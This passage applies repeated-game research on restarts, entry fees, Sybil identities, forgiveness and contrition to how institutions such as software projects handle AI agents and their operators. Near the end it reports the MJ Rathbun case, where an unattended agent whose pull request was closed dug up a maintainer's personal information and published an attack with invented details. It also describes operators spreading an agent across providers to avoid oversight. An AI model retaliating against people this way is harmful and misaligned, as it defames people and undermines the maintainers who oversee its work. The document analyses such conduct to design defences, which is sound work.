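The stakes can rise only as fast as the loss an agent would take by starting over. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) calculate how fast that is when two anonymous players follow an agreed sequence of actions. If one player departs from the sequence, the other leaves, and both start it again with someone else. Berker and Conitzer consider this especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which might hide their identity more easily than people.

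In their example, each player gets 4 per round at low trust, 5 at medium trust and 8 at full trust. A cheater gets 11 at medium trust and 14 at full trust. Suppose partners spend one round at low trust, one at medium trust and all later rounds at full trust. A player who starts over loses (8 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 7, while cheating at full trust gains only 6, so patient players don't cheat. If partners skip the medium round, a player who starts over loses only 4. Cheating in every second round and returning under a new name averages (4 + 14)/2 = 9, which is more than the 8 from steady cooperation.

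For very patient players, the general condition is that, at every step,

payoff given up so far > payoff from cheating now − payoff at full trust.

Berker and Conitzer call the opening stage a hazing period. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, it has to last two rounds, because one round of mutual defection loses a player only 1, which equals the gain from cheating. For less patient players, two rounds are enough only if the continuation probability is at least 0.62, the same minimum as for one round of dues.

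Relationships can also end by accident, and honest partners then have to go through the hazing period again. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, show that with the donation game's payoffs, cooperation is possible only if accidents follow no more than about half of all rounds. Well below that limit, partners already spend much of their time in the two-round hazing period: 19% if accidents follow 10% of rounds, and 51% if they follow 30%.

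A public record avoids much of this waste, because honest players keep their standing when a partner leaves.

Russell and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and the populations tended to settle on longer hazing periods than necessary. If players choose seven-move plans in the donation game, 17 plans are stable. One is permanent defection and the other 16 end in lasting cooperation, but only one of the 16 switches to lasting cooperation after just the two necessary rounds of defection. A newcomer who cooperates earlier than others expect does badly. Communities might therefore keep initiations that are too long simply because everyone is used to them. An institution that sets its own entry rules can shorten the initiation.

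The two sides don't have to sacrifice equal amounts at the start. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which both players eventually get 99 per round. The opening round with the smallest total sacrifice gives 50 to one player and 5 to the other, so together they give up 143, compared with 198 if both got nothing. An institution usually has a public name that it can't easily drop, so it has less need than an unknown agent to make a sacrifice at the start. This supports placing most of the sacrifice on the newcomer.

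Fleischmann and colleagues also point out that players who haven't cheated may still restart if they prefer the start of the game to what follows. A marketplace that gives free credit to every new account should expect agents to open many accounts.

### Entry fees

An entry fee has the same effect as dues, but it transfers money instead of giving up cooperation. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the community can divide newcomers' fees among everyone who took part in the previous period. If all players expect to use the same number of names, each gets back on average what they paid. Players can then cooperate fully except when someone makes a mistake.

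Some people might stay only to collect the payments, and others would leave too early to recover their fee. The institution could instead keep the money or give it to charity, but then honest newcomers would never get it back.

Schneider and Taudien find that well-chosen fees, paid back to borrowers, support more lending at every stage of an account's life than the best system with free accounts. But their borrowers are all alike, and fees work much less well when some are richer than others.

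Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with α = 0.1 and two groups, one of which values money a hundred times as much as the other. Cheating gains a player the equivalent of 1, and with 90% probability the offender is still present and needs a new name. A fee of 1.11 is enough to deter the poor, but deterring the rich takes a fee of about 111. The poor can expect only 10 from a lifetime of full cooperation, so they would never pay that much. Different fees lead to these results:

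| Fee | Poor players | Rich players |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | Join and cheat | Join and cheat |
| 1.11 to 10 | Join and behave | Join and cheat |
| 10 to 111 | Stay away | Join and cheat |
| 111 to 1,000 | Stay away | Join and behave |

No fee in the table gets both the poor and the rich to join and behave. In a software project, the poor might be students and hobbyists, while the rich could include a fraud ring or a careless company. Dues don't avoid the problem entirely. Friedman and Resnick note that if some players gain more from the game than others, the best dues also exclude some and fail to deter others.

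Agents' speed can make the necessary fee much higher. If an agent can cheat 50 customers before the marketplace bans it, the fee has to outweigh the gain from all 50. Limiting new accounts to one open deal at a time would reduce that gain, so the marketplace could charge a much lower fee.

### Bonds

Honest operators get a bond back, so they lose only the use of the money while the institution holds it. Even this may exclude people who can't raise the deposit. One advantage of fees, according to Friedman and Resnick, is that they don't require a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

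False accusations are expensive for honest operators. Suppose an operator gains $50 from misconduct, and the institution catches 60% of misconduct but also wrongly condemns 10% of honest acts. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 50 percentage points, so the deposit must be at least $100 to offset the gain. An honest operator loses an average of $10 each time the institution judges its work. Without false accusations, a deposit of about $83 would be enough, and honest operators would lose nothing.

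A software project therefore shouldn't withhold a deposit just because it rejects a change. As described earlier, clear failure by the agent explained only about a third of rejections in one large sample. The project should withhold a deposit only for misconduct it can show, such as false claims about tests. It also shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, since that would give it a reason to find fault.

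Deposits are harder to design when one operator has several accounts. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study blockchain networks in which operators can forfeit the money they have pledged as security. They prove that no forfeiture rule can prevent both attacks in which the attacker holds back some false identities and attacks in which several false identities act together. The theorem concerns those networks, but any institution that takes a deposit per account should consider that an operator might cheat with one account and keep the money behind the rest, or cheat with all of them before the institution can respond.

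### Many names at once

An operator with many accounts can also use them to support each other. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asks how a computer on a network can know that two strangers are separate parties. The computer can ask a trusted agency, test the strangers itself, or rely on what others say about them.

Tests have to demand something that one party couldn't do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a minute. Even then, a party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pose as 1,000 participants. If the tests aren't simultaneous, any party can pass as many times as it likes, one after another. A project that tests contributors as they arrive has this problem, and a puzzle easy enough for a student's laptop won't stop a well-funded operator.

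Relying on existing members to vet newcomers has similar limits. If a community admits anyone for whom three members vouch, three colluding members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even a single attacker with few resources can exploit honest members who don't coordinate their checks, by presenting one identity to three members, a second to the next three, and so on. In a community of 300, this yields 100 false identities.

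Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Some systems rely on such an authority implicitly, because they tell computers apart by a network address or a built-in hardware key that someone else issues. Douceur warns that a change to these identifiers, made for other reasons, can then weaken the system. An institution that accepts any GitHub account or phone number likewise depends on how easily an operator can get another one.

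### Reputation scores and false identities

Reputation scores that treat all accounts alike are also vulnerable to false identities. Cheng and Friedman proved this in 2005 for symmetric systems, which calculate scores only from the pattern of recorded dealings, so swapping two accounts' names and records would swap their scores.

An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole community with fake accounts that report the same dealings with one another as the real members do. The copy of the most respected member then has the same pattern of dealings as the original, so a symmetric system has no basis for giving it a lower score.

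The proof doesn't cover systems that start from particular trusted accounts. One such method, maximum flow, traces chains of work from the rater to the account being rated, and caps the account's score at the amount of work that can flow through those chains. Suppose an attacker has done ten hours of real work for a project's maintainers. The attacker can claim any amount of work between false accounts, but none of them can score more than ten, because every chain passes through those ten hours.

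Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, show that this isn't enough. A hundred false accounts could each score ten and together receive far more help than the attacker's work deserves. They therefore require the ratio of the accounts' total gain to the attacker's contribution to stay limited, however many accounts the attacker adds. A project could apply the same idea by giving all accounts that owe their standing to the same sponsor one shared allowance of review time.

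### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one for a given area of activity, such as one marketplace or a group of support forums. Players can still use ordinary names, but others defect against those who do. The policy of trusting newcomers and punishing offenders then works again. Newcomers don't have to accept bad treatment before they are trusted, and the poor aren't excluded by an entry fee.

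The identifier doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to hide it even from the intermediary, based on a cryptographic method called a blind signature. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has never applied before.
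3. The intermediary signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
4. The applicant takes out the sheet and uses it as proof that the identifier is genuine.

The intermediary knows who has an identifier but not which one each applicant has. It could still guess by watching which identifier appears just after someone applies, so applicants should wait a random amount of time before using theirs.

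More recent proposals for personhood credentials similarly aim to let someone prove that they are a real person and hold only one such credential, without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the credential would belong to the operator. Someone running a hundred agents would have one record for all of them, and the institution could ban that person without knowing their name.

People might lend or sell their credentials, though Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identity once it is widely used for other purposes. This may be too optimistic if a buyer pays well and the seller never expects to use that marketplace. The credential would still make each replacement harder, because the operator would have to find another willing person.

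The intermediary also has to be the only one in its area or share its records with any others, because otherwise a banned person could apply elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role, with fixed fees and regular audits.

Making one identifier cover a broader area makes a ban more effective but reduces privacy more. A single identifier for all open-source projects would let them exclude a persistent offender together, but it would also link everything each person does across them. Friedman and Resnick expect people to want identifiers that cover narrower areas for sensitive matters, such as support groups for alcoholics.

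The most practical remedy depends on what the institution already does. A public office often has to verify applicants anyway, so it can tie an agent's requests to a known person without charging a fee that might keep someone from a benefit. Marketplaces already handle money and can take deposits or delay payments. A volunteer software project has fewer such systems, so it would probably find it easier to start new agents on small tasks than to manage bonds or credentials.

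A mistaken permanent ban is also much worse when people can't replace their identifiers, because the banned person has no other way back. But bans don't have to be permanent just because identifiers are. In Friedman and Resnick's model, one period of punishment is enough to deter misconduct when names are permanent.

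## Deciding how often to forgive a bad act

Permanent exclusion after one bad act is too harsh when many bad acts are honest mistakes. But if an institution overlooks every bad act, operators have no reason to supervise their agents. An institution can be milder than permanent exclusion in two ways. Leniency means letting the first bad act pass without retaliating, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a bad act. Forgiveness is measured here as g, the probability that the institution cooperates at the next meeting after a bad act.

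The highest safe value of g depends on what an operator saves by behaving badly, what it loses if cooperation stops, and how often the institution recognises a returning offender.

### How one mistake traps two tit-for-tat players

Suppose a project and an agent's operator both play tit-for-tat, with b = 2 and c = 1. In the second round, a faulty test server approves a broken change and the agent submits it. From the project's side this looks like a defection.

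| Round | Agent's side | Institution | Payoffs (agent's side, institution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 2, −1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects in reply | −1, 2 |
| 4 | Defects in reply | Cooperates | 2, −1 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects in reply | −1, 2 |

Each side now averages 0.5 per round instead of 1, although neither ever wanted to take advantage of the other. Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the side due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the side due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until there is another mistake.

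In a very long game, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) therefore gives the average payoff as the mean of the four possible payoffs, which is again 0.5 here. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because it delays both the mistake that starts a quarrel and the mistake that would end it. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

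Mistakes do less damage in short relationships. If each side makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 82% of pairs get through ten meetings without one. Mistakes matter most with the agents an institution deals with every week, which are also the ones it gains most from keeping.

### Generous tit-for-tat

Molander showed that some unconditional generosity solves the problem without exposing a player to exploitation. A player of generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side has cooperated, and cooperates with probability g after it has defected. A quarrel then ends as soon as either side forgives. If both sides forgive with probability g, one mistake leads to an average of (1 − g)/g retaliations, which is nine at g = 0.1 and two at g = 1/3, instead of an endless series.

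Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives Molander's formula for how often to forgive a bad act. In a donation game that never ends, the probability of forgiving is 1 − c/b, where c is the donor's loss and b is the recipient's gain.

In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund published a computer experiment that began with 99 randomly chosen strategies that react only to the other side's last move, plus one very close to tit-for-tat. Strategies that earned more became more common. At first, the strategy closest to always defecting seemed about to take over. Then the near-copy of tit-for-tat spread, and much later a more generous strategy replaced it and all the others. The winner forgave about a third of defections, which is also the rate Molander's formula gives for the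 payoffs in that experiment.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves reduced the hundred strategies to three: permanent defection, near tit-for-tat and a generous strategy. They proved that, from a range of starting mixes, the generous strategy can drive out the other two, provided it doesn't forgive too often.

In the 1992 experiment, a generous strategy won only after a stricter one had made defectors rare, which is a reason for caution. A single institution can't count on defectors becoming rare, because those it turns away may survive by exploiting others.

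### The limit on safe forgiveness

The limit is easy to derive for games that may end. Suppose the institution always cooperates after a good act and cooperates with probability g after a bad one. By defecting once, the operator saves c now. With probability δ the two sides meet again, and the institution then withholds b with probability 1 − g. Defecting brings no gain as long as

δ(1 − g)b ≥ c, which means g ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

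When g = 0, this is the condition for tit-for-tat, and when δ = 1, it is Molander's limit. If b = 4c and δ = 7/8, so that the two sides can expect to meet eight times, g can be at most 0.71. The institution can then forgive about five in seven bad acts without giving the operator a reason to commit them.

In this formula, b and c are the operator's benefit and cost. In an earlier example, supervision cost the operator 1 per submission and a merged change brought 1.25. At δ = 7/8, that operator's limit is only 0.09. The project could raise this limit by making good conduct easier, for example by giving operators the tests it will run on their changes. If this halved the cost of supervision, the limit would rise to 0.54.

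In a game without an end, if the other player reacts only to the last act, no pattern of good and bad submissions earns an operator more than the better of always cooperating and always defecting. Two good submissions followed by a bad one, for example, would not earn more, because each bad act brings its own penalty at the next meeting, whatever came before it. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) relies on this result from earlier work.

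Lesigang and colleagues also consider a donation game with a third, partly cooperative act, in which a player gives up less and helps the other side less. This is like an operator doing half of the checking. With the numbers above, that operator saves only c/2, so the institution can forgive the lapse with a probability of up to 0.86.

Exactly at the limit, the operator earns the same whatever it does. Boerlijst and colleagues call a strategy that produces this result an equalizer, and they point out that it gives the other side no reason either to change its behaviour or to keep it. When Lesigang and colleagues simulated players who imitate successful strategies, the most robust equilibria were those in which players use few different acts. Equalizers are at the opposite extreme because they tolerate every act equally. An institution should therefore stay clearly below the limit.

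The formula leaves out errors and assumes an operator who weighs future losses. If an operator never reads the replies to its agent, no value of g will deter that operator. Refusing the agent's work still protects the institution, but the operator won't learn anything from the refusal.

Errors lower the limit. Suppose the institution cooperates after only a share p of good acts, because it misjudges some of them or has no time to look. The operator then has a reason to behave only if

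δ(p − g)b ≥ c.

The deterrent is the gap between how the institution treats good and bad acts. If p falls from 1 to 0.8, the limit on g falls from 0.71 to 0.51. A project that often ignores sound work must be harsher on bad work to give operators the same incentive, so it might do better to fix its queue first.

### What replacement does to the limit

An operator can also escape a sanction by replacing the sanctioned agent with one that the institution doesn't recognise. If the institution trusts newcomers, this has the same effect as forgiveness, though the institution didn't choose to forgive. If operators do this half the time, they effectively halve δ.

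The table again uses b = 4c and δ = 7/8. Its last column shows how long a quarrel over one honest mistake would last on average if both sides forgave at the highest safe rate and kept meeting.

| Sanctioned agents that return unrecognised | Effective δ | Highest safe g | Retaliations after one honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
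| 70% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 75% | 0.22 | None | – |

At 75%, even g = 0 no longer deters, because the operator saves c and expects to lose only 0.875c. Well before that point, most of the retaliation falls on honest agents, because they keep their names while many offenders escape it. Dues for newcomers would ease the limit, since an operator that replaced its agent would then lose something too.

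A longer sanction could also make up for replacement. If the institution refuses all dealings for two meetings, an agent that keeps its name loses b − c, or 3c, each time. Allowing for the chance that the meetings never happen, its expected loss over both is about 4.9c. If a quarter of offenders keep their names, the average loss across all offenders is about 1.2c, again more than the operator saved.

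But this works only if operators can't tell in advance whether they will escape. Those who know how to get a new account would ignore the threat. An honest agent suspended by mistake would lose the full 4.9c. So when replacement is common, making it harder is usually better than making sanctions longer.

### How people forgive when mistakes are possible

The most detailed evidence on how people handle such errors comes from an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). They had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In most sessions, the computer reversed each choice with a known probability of 1/16 or 1/8. Players learned when their own choice had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so any defection they saw might have been an accident.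 The benefit of cooperation to the partner was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost to the cooperator.

With an error rate of 1/8, people cooperated in 32% of rounds at the lowest ratio and in 49–61% at the others. They were also far more lenient than people in games without errors. In the games with errors that Fudenberg and colleagues classed as able to sustain cooperation, players cooperated in 63–77% of cases immediately after their partner's first defection. In games without errors, including those from two earlier experiments, the range was 13–42%. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

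The sessions with b = 4c show the effect of noise most directly:

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Resumed cooperation after starting to punish | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |

A moderate error rate made people more patient without reducing overall cooperation. At the higher error rate, cooperation fell even though people remained fairly lenient.

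Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated how well each would do against that mix. At b = 4c, the best strategy in use was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Ordinary tit-for-tat earned about 2% less. Grim, which stops cooperating forever after the first defection by either side, earned 19% less, and always defecting earned 29% less. Not cutting a partner off permanently mattered much more than whether to retaliate after one defection or two.

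When cooperating gave the other player only 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up, always defecting earned the most. An institution can't expect leniency to work as well when its operators gain little from cooperation.

These results don't transfer directly to a published policy. The players earned about $22 on average, knew the exact error rate and had to guess each other's strategies, whereas an operator can read an institution's rules. If a project announces that it retaliates only after two bad acts in a row, an operator can alternate between good and bad submissions and never face a sanction. With b = 4c, an operator earns 3c per meeting by always behaving well and 3.5c by alternating. If the project has the same costs and benefits, the operator's alternation lowers the project's average from 3c to c.

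Hardly anyone in the experiment alternated like this. Some strategies that defect in the first round and then play leniently would have earned slightly more than the best strategy anyone used, but nobody seems to have found them. An agent instructed to get as many changes accepted as possible might find such a pattern sooner.

A project can remain lenient without being so predictable. It can forgive at random, though operators may consider that unfair. It can also reduce an agent's access for a while, which spares an honest operator a complete refusal. If an operator normally has seven open submissions of equal value, cutting this to five for one period takes away the same benefit on average as forgiving with probability 5/7, or about 0.71, and otherwise refusing all seven.

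A stricter option is to let one bad act pass but end all dealings after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that this can be an equilibrium at b = 4c and δ = 7/8 if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. The risk of error gives the operator a reason not to defect deliberately, because a single accident in the next round would then end the relationship.

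The same accidents also hurt well-meaning pairs. If each side errs one time in eight, about 29% of such pairs will have two bad rounds in a row within eight meetings. The rule suits institutions that can check each bad act carefully before counting it.

### Contrition

A quarrel can also end because the offender accepts the punishment. In contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues credit to Robert Sugden's 1986 work, each player has a good or bad standing. Defecting is justified only when a player is in good standing and the other player is not. A player who defects without this justification falls into bad standing, and returns to good standing by cooperating. Players cooperate unless defecting is justified.

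The first three rounds of the table at the start of this section stay the same. The agent's side defects by mistake in round 2 and loses its good standing. In round 3 it cooperates while the institution defects, and the institution keeps its good standing because it is punishing that defection. But in round 4 the agent's side doesn't retaliate, because the punishment was justified. Both sides are now in good standing and go back to cooperating. Each has earned a total of 1 over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 2, so they share the loss from the mistake equally.

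Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that started with only permanent defectors and in which new strategies kept appearing. When the temptation to defect was high, 79 of 100 populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants, and 71 did when it was lower. Unlike generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat can spread among defectors because it doesn't keep giving to players who never give back.

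In *It's Payback Time* (2022), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues looked for something similar in the data from the Harvard experiment. Under their Payback strategy, the offender cooperates while the victim defects once, and then both resume cooperation. At b = 4c and an error rate of 1/8, two Payback players expect to earn 38.8 points from a game, compared with 30.6 for two tit-for-tat players and 19.6 for two who never forgive. Steady cooperation without errors would bring 48.

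Payback is efficient because it punishes only the offender. If both sides stop cooperating, neither gains anything, but if only one stops, the pair still produces half of its usual total. In a donation game without errors, a single accepted punishment is enough for Payback to sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least c/b, the same condition as for permanent exclusion.

Payback is also an equilibrium in every version of the experiment, while tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in none. Payback is an equilibrium even when b = 1.5c, where Fudenberg and colleagues had concluded that permanent defection was the only equilibrium. It barely qualifies there, since it needs a δ of about 0.85 and the experiment used 0.875. That may be why so few people managed to cooperate in that version.

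When Bigoni and colleagues estimated the players' strategies again with Payback included, it accounted for 7–17% of players, and the estimated share of tit-for-tat fell to zero in four of the six versions. So some people who seemed to be playing tit-for-tat may have been accepting punishment as well as giving it. The evidence for this is modest, because Payback and tit-for-tat fit the data about equally well in a comparison with fewer strategies. Lenient strategies still account for at least half of the players at b = 4c with an error rate of 1/8.

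### What repair could mean for an operator

In a software project, the equivalent of Payback would be letting an operator make up for a bad act and keep its name. The operator could undo the damage, explain the cause, and change the agent's instructions or permissions to prevent a repeat. It could also supply a carefully checked fix that the project already wanted, while the operator's own submissions wait.

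An apology alone isn't enough, because an agent can write one with almost no effort. In the model, the offender gives something of value and gets nothing back at that meeting. Repair must likewise burden the operator, and preferably help the institution.

Repair has to be hard enough to deter operators from misbehaving and making amends afterwards. It also has to be easier than starting over under a new name, or operators will abandon the old name and the institution will lose the record. In the earlier example, starting over had to cost an operator at least $25 to deter misconduct. Repair has to meet the same minimum, because an operator will choose whichever is cheaper. If a new name costs $40 in dues and lost time, repair that costs about $30 would deter misconduct and still give the operator a reason to keep the old name. If a new name costs $5, no form of repair can both deter misconduct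 and give the operator a reason to stay.

Contrition also requires both sides to agree about what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues show that it fails when one player misperceives the other's act. Suppose a project wrongly concludes that an agent sent a false test report and refuses its next submission. The operator knows the report was true, so it sees the refusal as an unprovoked defection and retaliates. The project believes its refusal was justified, so it treats the retaliation as a second offence. The two sides are then back in the tit-for-tat trap, again averaging 0.5 per round.

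Institutions that deal with agents should expect such disputes. In the Matplotlib case, the agent's post described the refusal as prejudice, while the maintainers were applying a rule about human involvement. Peralta and colleagues could see no reason for about a third of the rejections they studied. In those cases, an operator can't tell whether the rejection was a sanction or the result of a lack of time. An institution that wants contrite operators should state what it thinks the agent did, show the evidence, and let the operator correct it before the sanction starts.

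If the project is generous and forgives with some probability, the quarrel ends even when the two sides never agree on who began it. So an institution could ask for repair when the facts are clear and rely on forgiveness when they aren't.

Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, also recovers from misperceptions. A player cooperates if both sides made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, so a mistake leads to one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. But the strategy cooperates every other round with an agent that always defects, which makes it a poor choice for an institution that expects adversarial agents. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used it, and at b = 4c it would have earned about 15% less than the best strategy in use.

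### When forgiveness collapses and when it recovers

Institutions and operators adjust as they learn how others behave, so the general level of forgiveness can change over time. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 players with two traits each: the chance of cooperating after the other side cooperates (reciprocity) and the chance of cooperating after it defects (g). After everyone had played everyone else, each player shifted both traits slightly in the direction that would most increase its own payoff. The benefit of cooperation, b, was twice its cost, c.

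In every simulated population, forgiveness first fell to almost zero because the players started with random traits, and most responded too weakly to the other player's conduct to make cooperating with them worthwhile. Cooperating more raises a player's payoff only against someone whose reciprocity exceeds their forgiveness by more than c/b. The same gap, p − g, determines whether an institution deters misconduct, though the condition here does not include the chance that the game will end.

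When all the players learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When some learned faster than others, it moved to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat, with g near 1 − c/b, or one-half. This happened because some slow learners had started out highly reciprocal and still were when forgiveness reached its lowest point, so it became worthwhile again for others to cooperate with them.

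Forgiveness then rose until it reached the limit. Once average forgiveness passed about one-half, a few players began to exploit the others by reciprocating less. The rest became less forgiving, nearly all the exploiters returned to reciprocating, and the population gradually settled. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with varied learning rates and 500 with a uniform rate. The populations with varied rates always recovered, and those with a uniform rate never did.

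Small random changes in strategy can also rescue cooperation, with an effect similar to that of variety in learning rates. But no amount of variety helped at low ratios of b to c, and in populations of only ten players the outcome depended partly on chance.

The model's players differ from institutions and AI agents in that they all have the same role, know which change would benefit them most, and cannot return under a new name. Still, the model separates two responses that institutions tend to combine when agents cause trouble. A project can stop forgiving bad submissions while still treating good ones well, or it can become slower and less welcoming to everyone. In the model, cooperation recovers after the first response because good conduct is still rewarded. The second response narrows the gap between p and g, which weakens operators' reason to supervise their agents.

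The collapse also suggests that copying other institutions' rules can be risky. If many projects tighten their rules at the same time after the same incident, few may still reliably reward good agents. A project with little trouble of its own could keep its existing rules for a while, and a project that has tightened its rules could raise g again in small steps, stopping when bad submissions start to increase.

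## Telling careless operators from adversarial ones and grading the response

The limit on forgiveness applies equally to every bad act, whether the operator planned it or only failed to prevent it. An institution may want to treat the two differently, but it rarely knows what an operator intended. In the Matplotlib case, even several days of investigation didn't establish the operator's intent.

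### What the Matplotlib maintainers could know

When an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request, the maintainers could tell that it broke their rule requiring a human who understands the change. Shambaugh describes closing it as routine. The operator could have been someone who had never read the rule or someone deliberately testing it, and the maintainers had no evidence of which. They didn't need to know yet, because closing the pull request was the right response in either case.

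The blog post was much more serious. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It then argued that he had rejected its code out of insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. The maintainers could see how bad the post was, but not whether anyone had ordered it. Shambaugh thought probably nobody had, because people often leave OpenClaw agents to run unattended. He could not ask the operator, since anyone can run such an agent on their own computer without registering it.

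Over the next few days, the agent apologised, but the post stayed up and the agent kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh also obtained its GitHub activity, which showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that no person was typing each step, but weak evidence about intent, because the operator could have started the session with an order to hit back at anyone who got in the way.

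The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement Shambaugh published, they said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to manage its own schedule and write a blog. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported the angry reactions, they only told it to act more professionally. They didn't explain why they had kept it running for six more days.

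The operator also published the agent's standing instructions, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. None of the instructions called for attacking anyone. The operator said they didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an agent. The speed of the research, the style of the text and the lack of further attacks pointed to the agent acting alone. But the operator was anonymous, had waited six days, and could have made up the statement and the instructions.

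Even in the 75% scenario, an operator who tells an agent not to ask before responding has chosen not to know what it will say. The law often calls this recklessness, which falls somewhere between an honest mistake and an attack.

The project had reason to block the agent in all three scenarios. The operator's intent mattered more for later decisions, such as whether the operator could return with another agent and on what terms.

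### Cooperation when intentions are visible

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how people behave when they can see each other's intentions. They extended the Harvard experiment on forgiveness, using its higher error rate of 1/8. In the new sessions with errors, each player saw both what the partner had chosen and whether the computer had reversed it. With the earlier sessions used for comparison, 338 people took part. They cooperated in the following shares of rounds:

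| | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5c | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| b = 4c | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Once players could see intentions, cooperation returned to about the level of games without errors. Most players ignored any change the computer had made to their partner's choice. Rand and colleagues estimate that 77% of players at b = 1.5c and 69% at b = 4c used strategies that ignored outcomes. These figures include the 18% and 10% of players, respectively, who defected whatever their partner did. When the partner's choice and the outcome differed, players' next move matched the choice 82% of the time.

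Players also used simpler strategies when they could see their partner's intentions. At b = 4c, 81% of the cooperative strategies depended on at most the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues suggest that people used longer histories partly to work out what their partner meant. An institution that can't see an operator's intentions has the same reason to examine more of the operator's record.

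Some players did respond to outcomes. At b = 4c, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident. An institution shouldn't copy them, because an agent's failed attempt to steal a project's publishing key is as much evidence about its operator as a successful theft.

The experiment is a limited guide for institutions because the computer reported intentions truthfully and for free, and players couldn't make errors less likely by being careful. Ignoring outcomes is sensible if accidents happen to everyone equally. But an agent's errors depend partly on how well its operator supervises it, so a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad choice even if nobody intended harm.

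### Evidence of intent and how operators can fake it

No institution can read an operator's mind, but several kinds of evidence could partly replace the computer's report.

| Evidence | What would suggest carelessness | How an operator can fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | No order to do harm | Writing a new version afterwards | A fingerprint of the file, published before the agent started |
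| Logs | No order or approval before the act | Deleting or editing messages | Copies from the model's provider or the agent's host |
| A named operator who answers | A prompt account that fits the other evidence | Using a stand-in | A check of who they are and whether they control the account |
| Repair | Stopping the agent and undoing the damage | Doing it only to regain access | Little, but the institution still benefits |

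A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents. The code changes if anyone alters the file. It can prove that the instructions existed on a certain date, but not that the agent followed them or that the operator didn't order an attack in a separate message.

Logs from a third party would help tell careless operators from adversarial ones, but they may be incomplete or not exist. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If an operator runs a downloaded model at home, there is no provider to ask. Honest operators may also refuse to hand over full logs that contain passwords or customers' data, so an institution should ask only for the part around the incident.

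Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to be the operator to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is an easy way to check that someone controls an account, but it doesn't show whether they are telling the truth about what they did with it. A person who gives their real name has more to lose from lying, which is one reason to give named operators more benefit of the doubt.

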